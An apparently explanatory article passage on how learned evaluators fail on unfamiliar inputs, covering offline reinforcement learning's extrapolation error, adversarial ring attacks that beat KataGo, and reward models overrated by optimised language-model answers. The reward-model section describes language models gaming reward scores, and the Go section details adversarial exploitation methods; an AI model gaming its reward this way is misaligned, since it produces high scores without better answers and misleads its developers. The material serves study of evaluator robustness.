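visits to reach it. With α = 0.5 and d = 11, that is about 262,000 visits, while a search that goes through the tree level by level needs at most about 4,100. In a game, a whole branch that the value head overrates would draw visits away in much the same way.

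*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested how much extra search helps Leela in positions from human games. An engine's estimate of the result should barely change after the move it recommends is played. With eight times as much search, up to 3,200 positions per move, the number of serious disagreements between the two estimates fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. These were ordinary positions, so the test is better evidence about how slowly search removes errors in general than about coverage gaps.

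As in the small solved game described earlier, good play can hide an evaluator's errors. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* found more of these errors in larger games by making trained AlphaZero programs play the move their search ranked lowest. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, the programs reached 52,768 different endgame positions with a squared value error above 1. The average error in these positions was 2.36, out of a maximum of 4. In four-by-four noughts and crosses, the researchers found more than 10,000 positions that three separately trained networks all misjudged. An opponent can try to steer the game into such positions even when the program plays well.

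### How an error enters the training labels

In a game, a wrong score can lead to a bad move, but it doesn't change the evaluator. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, the evaluator's own scores become part of its training labels, so an error about an unfamiliar situation can spread to familiar ones.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will earn if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Each training example records a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. The standard method, Q-learning, trains Q(s, a) towards the label

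r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all possible actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This is bootstrapping, because the label includes the evaluator's own estimate for the next state.

The training data may not include some of those actions in state s′, so their estimates come from extrapolation. The label uses the highest estimate, just as the chess program picks the highest-scoring move. If an action missing from the data is greatly overestimated, the label will be too high as well.

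Suppose the best recorded action in s′ is worth 1, but the network values an unrecorded action at 10. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the label for the action that led to s′ is 9.9 when it should be 0.99. Once the network has learned that label, the label for the action one step earlier becomes about 9.8. Ten steps before s′, it is still about 9.0. The network therefore gives high values to familiar actions that lead towards s′, and collecting more examples of those same actions would only reinforce the false labels.

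AlphaZero's value head mostly avoids this problem because it is trained on game results. An NNUE trained on another engine's scores also avoids it, because its own scores don't affect its labels. An NNUE trained on scores from its own searches is more vulnerable.

The feedback can make the errors grow without limit. Suppose there is one state, every action leads back to it, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of every action is zero. There are two actions, but the data contain only action 1. The evaluator has a single weight w and estimates the value of action 1 as w and of action 2 as 2w. If w is 0.1, action 2 has the higher estimate, 0.2, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the label for action 1 is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Fitting that label almost doubles w. After ten rounds, w is about 93.

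If w had started at −0.1, the maximum would have selected action 1, and the estimate would have slowly shrunk towards zero instead of growing as the overestimate does.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes the same loop in neural networks. Raising the value of a recorded action also tends to raise the values of similar unrecorded ones. These higher values raise the next set of labels, and the estimates can diverge towards infinity during training.

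An online agent, which collects new data as it learns, can escape this loop by taking the overrated action, getting a lower reward than it predicted, and training on that result. Overestimates can even be useful, because they lead the agent to try new actions. An offline agent has only a fixed dataset, so it can never test the action.

Online correction can take time. In the one-weight example, w shrinks only once action 2 makes up more than about 96% of the training examples, because the same weight has to fit both actions. A neural network can adjust its estimates for different actions more independently, but old examples can still slow the correction.

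*For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports the problem in online training too. When a network received more features describing the state and action in a simulated walking task, its value estimates sometimes jumped and the agent's rewards dropped at the same time. Limiting the labels to the range of values the network had estimated for recorded actions kept the estimates stable until new experience could correct them.

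### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how severe it could be. Their main test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to move forward. They trained it with DDPG, in which one network estimates Q and another learns to choose the action with the highest estimate.

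The experiments tested offline agents on three datasets. For the first, a DDPG agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions, and a new agent then learned from everything the DDPG agent had recorded. For the second, two agents learned simultaneously from the same growing dataset, but only one controlled the robot. For the third, a fully trained agent recorded a million steps of expert behaviour.

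On all three datasets, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. On the expert data, it quickly learned to prefer actions that the expert never took, and it failed to learn the task.

On the second dataset, both agents used the same method and trained on identical examples, yet the one that didn't control the robot did worse in every trial. The controlling agent's value estimates also stayed stable. When that agent overrated an action, it would try the action and record what happened. The other agent's mistakes didn't affect which data was collected.

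This comparison alone doesn't prove that unfamiliar actions were responsible, but two further tests support that explanation. The first used the researchers' own method, BCQ, which chooses among actions that resemble those in the data. A setting limits how far its choices can depart from those actions. On expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable as the researchers raised this limit.

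In the second test, the agents trained on two much simpler tasks using only 5,000 steps of completely random behaviour. DDPG succeeded on both. The researchers argue that this is because random behaviour covers enough of such small tasks, so an offline agent can do well without expert examples if the data show what its possible actions do.

BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting agent on every main task. One of these tasks used a fourth dataset of 100,000 steps, collected by an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. On the clean expert data, copying the expert worked best.

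The team also tried using disagreement between networks to avoid unfamiliar actions. They trained ensembles of four and ten networks on the expert data and taught the agent to choose the actions on which the networks agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the agent still didn't keep to the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. As in the earlier ensemble examples, agreement between the networks didn't mean the data supported an action.

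The error can occur without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states. The best behaviour is to take action 1 in the first state, which earns a reward of 1, and then take action 0 in the second state to return to the first. The data contain only these two steps. An older method, which estimates an action's value from examples of the same action in similar states, correctly learns both values, about 5.3 for action 1 and 4.7 for action 0 when γ = 0.9. But it has only one example of each action, so it uses the same two values in both states. It therefore also chooses action 1 in the second state, where that action earns nothing.

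### Evidence from other tasks

The main Hopper results come from one learning method, with five runs per setting, so they don't show how common the problem is. Gulcehre and colleagues tested a different method, Double DQN, on Atari video games. Double DQN was designed to reduce the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates. It still overestimated severely when it learned from fixed data, and more so with smaller datasets.

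Gulcehre and colleagues then removed the maximum from training and used the next action recorded in the data instead. Their version chose the highest-valued action only when it played. This greatly reduced overestimation. Their version scored about as well as Double DQN with the full dataset, and much better with far less data. The maximum during training was therefore an important part of the problem, though it did little visible harm when data were plentiful.

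In another experiment, the researchers compared expert data from a three-dimensional game with data in which the expert had taken random actions a quarter of the time. Copying the data worked worse when it included random actions, but the offline reinforcement learning methods did as well or better. The researchers think the random actions helped by showing the agents more of what could happen.

### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

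Recent research still treats extrapolation as a central problem. *SMAC* (2026) describes errors in value estimates as the main problem offline methods try to overcome. Most methods keep the agent close to recorded actions, leave unseen actions out of the labels, or lower their estimated values. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how extrapolated values enter the labels and spread through training.

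Better coverage isn't always enough. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, created datasets of up to a billion steps for four difficult simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times more than usual. They made sure the data covered the necessary behaviour and removed some goals that might have required extrapolation. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four methods failed completely at the hardest task, moving eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters improved results on some tasks but didn't solve all of them.

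Park and colleagues attribute much of this to how many steps ahead an agent has to plan. Every bootstrapped label contains some error, and the errors add up as values pass backwards from one step to the next. One of the four methods only copied the data and used no value estimates, so these errors can't explain its failure. They argue that long tasks also make it harder to learn which action to take in each state.

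One experiment tested how the number of bootstrapping steps affects value estimates. It used a simulated combination lock, in which an agent must choose the right action in each of a long series of states and starts again after any mistake. The training data covered all the necessary steps. One agent learned from ordinary labels, which use an estimate after one step, and another from labels that added up the actual rewards over 64 steps before using an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, a value has to pass through about 4,096 one-step labels to get from the end to the beginning, but only about 64 of the longer ones. The one-step agent's performance fell faster as the lock got longer.

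Bootstrapping can therefore cause serious errors even when the data have no important gap. It can also turn a small extrapolation error into a large one over a long task. Longer labels shorten the planning problem, but *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this can remove information needed to identify the best behaviour.

An agent that avoids every unfamiliar action may miss a better one that differs only slightly from those in the data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 method, DMG, whose labels combine the values of recorded actions with those of actions close to them. This reduces overestimation while still letting the agent generalise a little beyond its data.

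## Go programs defeated by unfamiliar shapes

Search can lead a program into positions that its evaluator overrates, and an opponent who knows where the errors are can steer it there on purpose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu built on AlphaZero's design. The opponent plays like a beginner and loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human.

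### Groups, liberties and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, which removes the group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

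An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent can play there only if the move fills the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes always has another liberty, so the opponent can't capture it, and players call it alive. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing some of the stones around it first. The result of this race depends largely on which side has more liberties.

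A cyclic group is a ring of connected stones that encloses some enemy stones. In the attack on KataGo, the opponent places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for a few months might find the right moves. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, then loses the whole ring.

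### An opponent trained against KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained their opponent on games against fixed copies of KataGo. They used only the opponent's moves as training examples, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the opponent searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent started from random weights, so its first games were against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, the researchers switched to stronger versions, and later allowed KataGo more search.

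The first successful opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The opponent took one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board. Under the rules of these games, which KataGo had also trained on, the area around those stones didn't count for KataGo until it had captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, the opponent passed too, and KataGo lost. The opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

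In a sample of 250 such games, KataGo's value head always predicted a winning chance above 99.5% after KataGo's last move. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were too different from KataGo's self-play games. The opponent's network, which had trained on such games, predicted a 98.6% chance on average that the opponent would win, and the opponent won 98.8% of the time. Neural networks can therefore learn to evaluate these positions, so missing training data is the more likely cause of KataGo's errors.

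The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a new opponent, which discovered the ring attack. Training this opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The table shows the new opponent's results against KataGo without the passing restriction.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Opponent's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
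| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than the best humans when it searches only 128 positions per move.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the opponent captured the ring. The opponent's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

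Extra search helped when the capture was close enough for the search to reach it. A Go expert on the team went through ten games that KataGo had lost while searching 1,600 positions per move, and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When it searched 500,000 positions, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five positions from games it had lost with a search of 1 million, it still chose a losing move after searching 1 billion. Further training had also made the opponent's attack harder to detect in time. In the opponent's wins against KataGo with 10 million positions per move, an average of 8.4 moves separated KataGo's last chance from the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version of the opponent that faced much less search.

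The opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The opponent was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the opponent's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, so the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one program's weights.

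### Counting around a loop

KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks rings are both rare in the training data and difficult for this kind of network. In a 2023 reply to *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attack, he pointed out that KataGo's network is convolutional. In each convolutional layer, a point receives information only from its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty has to travel from stone to stone. Wu suggested that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones.

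A simplified version shows why this would fail on a ring. Number the stones in a straight chain from left to right, let l_i be the number of liberties next to stone i, and suppose that no two stones share a liberty. The running totals from the left and from the right are

A_i = l_i + A_(i−1) and B_i = l_i + B_(i+1).

In a chain with two ends, A_i and B_i are the running totals of liberties from each end up to stone i. Both include that stone's own liberties, l_i, so A_i + B_i − l_i is the correct count for the whole chain. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep growing with every layer. In a ring with 20 stones and six liberties, each total has gone round twice after 40 layers and reached 12, so the network counts about 24 liberties. It would rate the ring as very safe even when the opponent was close to capturing it.

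According to Wu, small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear constantly in the training data. A correct method for large rings would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity. Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of games contain large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason, so training would do little to push the network toward that method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of network design and scarce data was the main reason for the failure.

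Wu based the estimate partly on how rarely such rings appear in professional games, and nobody has published a count for KataGo's self-play. If the estimate is right, rings were rare in the data but not missing. KataGo's public training run had produced about 93 million games by April 2026, so even one game in 10,000 would have supplied about 9,000 examples. But rings differ in size, liberties, eyes and what they enclose, and many particular kinds may never have appeared.

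Self-play could also have given the rings misleading labels. When KataGo plays against itself, both sides evaluate a ring as safe, so neither is likely to attack it. Most rings would then survive, and the game results would match the mistaken evaluation.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the loop by building pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and had a gap in the other, but the liberties, the safety of every group and the best next moves were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The opponent's strange style of play can't explain this, because it was the same in both positions. The result fits both explanations, because closing the gap makes the shape rarer and creates the loop that the running totals can't handle.

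Miscounted liberties may not be the only fault. KataGo's inputs already include some liberty counts calculated by ordinary code, and its network has components that combine information from the whole board in one layer. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu described another rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of its diagonal points the opponent holds. On a ring, two eyes that fail this check can still keep the group alive. Beginners make the same mistake, but Wu said people usually understand the exception soon after someone explains it, while a network needs many examples.

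### Adding rings to the training data

In December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. Wu chose these positions from the opponent's games and added variations by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

Just before this change, Wang's opponent won all 50 games against a KataGo network with 60 blocks of layers. By May 2023, it won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against an updated version of the same network, even though KataGo didn't search. KataGo's ordinary training also continued during this period, but the network's internal response to a ring changed much more than in similar stretches of earlier training. Networks of three different convolutional designs improved at about the same rate for a given amount of data.

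Wu added examples of these rings to KataGo's training without changing the network, and most of the errors disappeared. This is good evidence that the network's design didn't prevent KataGo from judging the rings correctly. But the errors came back when the researchers continued training their opponent against the improved KataGo. The opponent then won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it examined 100,000. The opponent still used a ring, but in one game it built the ring in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

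Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. The table shows how often new attackers beat each defended program. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the defender.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's training cost (% of defender's) |
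|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| The same | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| The same, against the "gift" attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo with added rings, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| The same | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| The same | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| The same, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81 | 5 |
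| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The May 2024 version of KataGo defended poorly against new rings. In February 2024, Wu had added positions to its training data from the attackers that beat the December version. The ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 positions fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 positions fell from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker against the May version. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of its games. This extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41,000 for KataGo's own training.

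In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back. It can't, because most versions of Go forbid a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. The sequence also revives a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead. KataGo trained with this rule, and one of its inputs even marks the moves the rule forbids.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, Wu reported that changing the version of the repetition rule had no effect on the network's outputs in these positions. Wu thinks the network learned to ignore the difference between versions because it almost never matters and because the same shape is usually harmless. The two-weight evaluator trained only on level positions ignored material for a similar reason. Search corrects the gift mistake more easily than a mistake about a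 ring, because the gift trap is only two or three moves deep.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Since KataGo could learn to beat any fixed attacker, Tseng and colleagues tried to train it until no new attack worked. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength in normal play. After nine rounds, it was still far stronger than any human, though about 107 Elo weaker than before the training.

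Each new version of KataGo soon beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games when it searched 256 positions per move. Every attacker still used rings, but the attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. KataGo had to learn to defend against these variations more or less one at a time, although a person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against all of them.

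The researchers also trained two attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only about 4% and 5% at 4,096. The retraining therefore made KataGo harder to beat. However, the final attacker from the rounds won 42% of games even at 65,536 positions, so KataGo was still vulnerable at high levels of search.

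Over the nine rounds, training the attackers also took 18 times as much computing power as retraining KataGo to resist them. The nine attackers, each developed from the last, covered only a small sample of the possible rings. This much variety wasn't enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether several hundred different attackers would be.

In the *Beyond the Board* discussion, Wu explained why a network might need so many examples of rings. A ring can have a large eye, a small one or none. It can be in a race with the stones inside it, the stones outside it or both, and each group can have a different number of liberties. Ordinary races between groups vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. Wu thinks too little of this knowledge carries over to rings.

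### A transformer with the same weakness

The third defence also tested the idea that convolution causes the problem. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer, in which every layer can combine information from the whole board. They trained it from scratch through self-play. When it searched 32,768 positions per move, it played about as well as the best humans by their estimate, and it won two of three games against professionals.

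The original attacker had never trained against a transformer, and it won only 2.5% of games against this one at 512 positions per move. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 positions per move. Its training used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer's, mainly because the transformer was trained so briefly. A human expert could also carry out the attack.

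For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in nearly the same way. The attacker they had developed against the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited wasn't peculiar to transformers. As both networks got better at Go, the original opponent beat them more easily. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

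The transformer also misjudged a ring the team had built by hand on an 11-by-11 board, where information has only a short distance to travel. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness. It could still be why KataGo's original network fails, while the transformer fails for some other reason. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They mention that another group's network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, but not perfectly.

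Neither the transformer nor the original KataGo had trained on Wu's ring positions, and missing or rare data would explain why both failed. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, because a program that only plays against its equal gains little by exploring such positions. They don't exclude a more general weakness of deep learning.

The results so far suggest that KataGo initially failed on rings because its training data contained too few of them. It is less clear why it keeps failing after training on thousands of them. The added games may still cover too few kinds of ring, since each new attacker finds a kind they don't include. But how many kinds a network has to see depends on how well it generalises, which depends on its design and training method as well as its data.

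A fairer test would compare four networks of similar strength, using a convolutional network and a transformer, each trained with and without added rings. Researchers would then test all four on kinds of rings that none had trained on, and train new attackers against each with the same computing budget. Existing experiments cover every combination except a transformer trained with added rings, but the networks they use differ greatly in strength.

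### KataGo in 2026

KataGo may now have such a network. In the summer of 2026, it released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them in *Transformers are here* as significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. KataGo's notes on two other strong networks, added in March and April 2026, don't mention rings.

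In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the problem unsolved, because the network can still misjudge a large enough ring with an unusual combination of eyes and liberties. The strongest published measurement of this weakness is the 56% win rate against the May 2024 version, and KataGo has changed too much since then for that figure to describe its current networks.

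## Reward models scoring unfamiliar text

Wang and colleagues deliberately trained an opponent to find KataGo's errors. Developers who train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model can unintentionally train it to find the reward model's errors, because the training favours any answer that scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates.

### Learning scores from comparisons

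A reward model usually learns from comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry formula, given by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) in *RewardBench 2*, turns the two scores into the probability of that choice:

Pr(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For each comparison, the loss is

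log(1 + e^(r(rejected answer) − r(chosen answer))).

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built a reward model. The researchers took a language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and trained the rest to output a single number as a score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the training loss, so they then added a constant to make the average score of human-written answers zero.

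Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developers change the language model itself to maximise

average score − c · KL.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the original model, and c sets the penalty for moving. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and only about 10 for N = 60,000.

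### A rising score and falling quality

The answers in the comparisons come from models available when the data were collected. As optimisation proceeds, the language model writes answers that those models would rarely have written, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the result as high scores without better answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. Instead of humans, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the proxy's score and the gold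 model's score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with N up to 60,000.

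Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same ones four times gave none. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

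Choosing the highest score selects errors, as it does in chess, but ordinary random errors can't explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. For each extra point of proxy score, the expected gold score then rises by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, the true score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. This effect reduces the gain but never turns it into a loss, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, where the two scores are no longer correlated.

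That is an inference, because they didn't test it by identifying the missing types of answer, adding them to the data and retraining. The gold model is also a learned evaluator and may score the same strange answers wrongly, so the true fall in quality could be larger or smaller than the curve shows.

A similar curve appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions took a different medical test. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The curve alone therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap in comparison data.

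### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If an answer appears in none of the comparisons, its expected reward is still μ, because the comparisons contain no information about it.

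M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of answers suits a given prompt, nobody can expect to do better than the best of about 2pM random draws. This limits the average gain over μ:

gain ≤ s · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The KL divergence K sets a separate limit of s · √(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the data limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

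The independence assumption means that knowing about one answer reveals nothing about another, so every uncompared answer falls in a complete coverage gap. Real reward models do generalise, but the simple model still helps to explain Gao's curve. Its ideal evaluator gives every uncompared answer the average score, so optimising against that evaluator can stop helping but can't do harm on average. The gold score can fall only if the reward model rates some answers more highly than its data justify.

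Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gain at any N. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The first two are nearly tied, but √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

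The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, and a single language model wrote all the training answers. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of more varied prompts. Adding comparisons of answers in new styles might improve the reward model faster or slower than adding prompts did.

### Best-of-N and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the word "coverage" for how readily the original language model writes good answers. They compare that model, π, with a better one, π*, and define

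C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y that π* writes.

If π* always gives one answer that π writes once in 100 tries, C is 100.

They assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the original model's answers, is ε². True rewards lie between 0 and R. Once N is large enough relative to C, they prove that best-of-N falls short of π* by at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε.

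As N grows, the first term shrinks because a good answer becomes more likely, while the second grows because more tries also turn up more answers that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow roughly in proportion to √N · ε. They also prove that even with the ideal N, best-of-N can do worse than another method using the same reward model.

A low average error can be misleading. Suppose the language model writes a certain worthless answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model gives it a score of 1 when the correct score is 0. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, and always below 1. Its average squared error is only 0.0001, but the worthless answer gets the highest score whenever it is among the N answers sampled. That happens 0.1% of the time with N = 10, 9.5% with N = 1,000 and 63% with N = 10,000.

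If the original model never writes a type of answer, best-of-N can't select it, even if the reward model would overrate it. Reinforcement learning can reach such answers gradually, because each training step builds on the changes made by earlier steps.

Huang and colleagues also designed a method that limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. With a tenfold limit, the worthless answer would appear at most about once in 1,000 tries, however many candidates the method examined. They prove that, with the right setting, the method's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible for a given C and ε.

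They tested both methods on questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on school mathematics problems for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
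| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Best-of-N made the answers worse only with the weakest reward model. Across all the tasks, many differences between the methods were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the cautious method, because the researchers used its best setting but kept N fixed.

### New languages, prompts and styles

The clearest recent test of how reward models score unfamiliar text keeps the meaning the same and changes the language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) took prompts and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 languages. They scored the translations and the originals with four reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges. Scores were higher in languages with less training data. Across the languages, the reward models' average scores had a rank correlation of −0.81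 with each language's share of a large web archive.

The usual test of a reward model, how often it gives the better of two answers a higher score, barely shows whether it scores one language higher than another. One reward model scored the better answer higher in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But when the researchers set a single pass mark for all languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. A poor answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

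The Bradley–Terry loss allows this kind of shift. If each comparison involves two answers in the same language, adding a constant to every Ukrainian score changes neither the loss nor which answer scores higher. More Ukrainian comparisons of that kind wouldn't correct the shift, because the missing data are comparisons between languages. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the prompted judges, which give marks from 1 to 5, showed a similar bias.

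Zhou and colleagues also found higher scores in languages where the underlying language model assigned the text lower probability. Within a single language, though, less probable answers to chat prompts mostly scored lower. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't always raise a score. A language's share of the web is also only a rough guide to how many comparisons in that language a reward model was trained on.

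Reward models also make more wrong choices on unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a test in which accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data, 70.29% with translated prompts and 65.69% after random words replaced some of those in the answers. (The random words may have spoiled some of the better answers, so not all of that drop need be error.)

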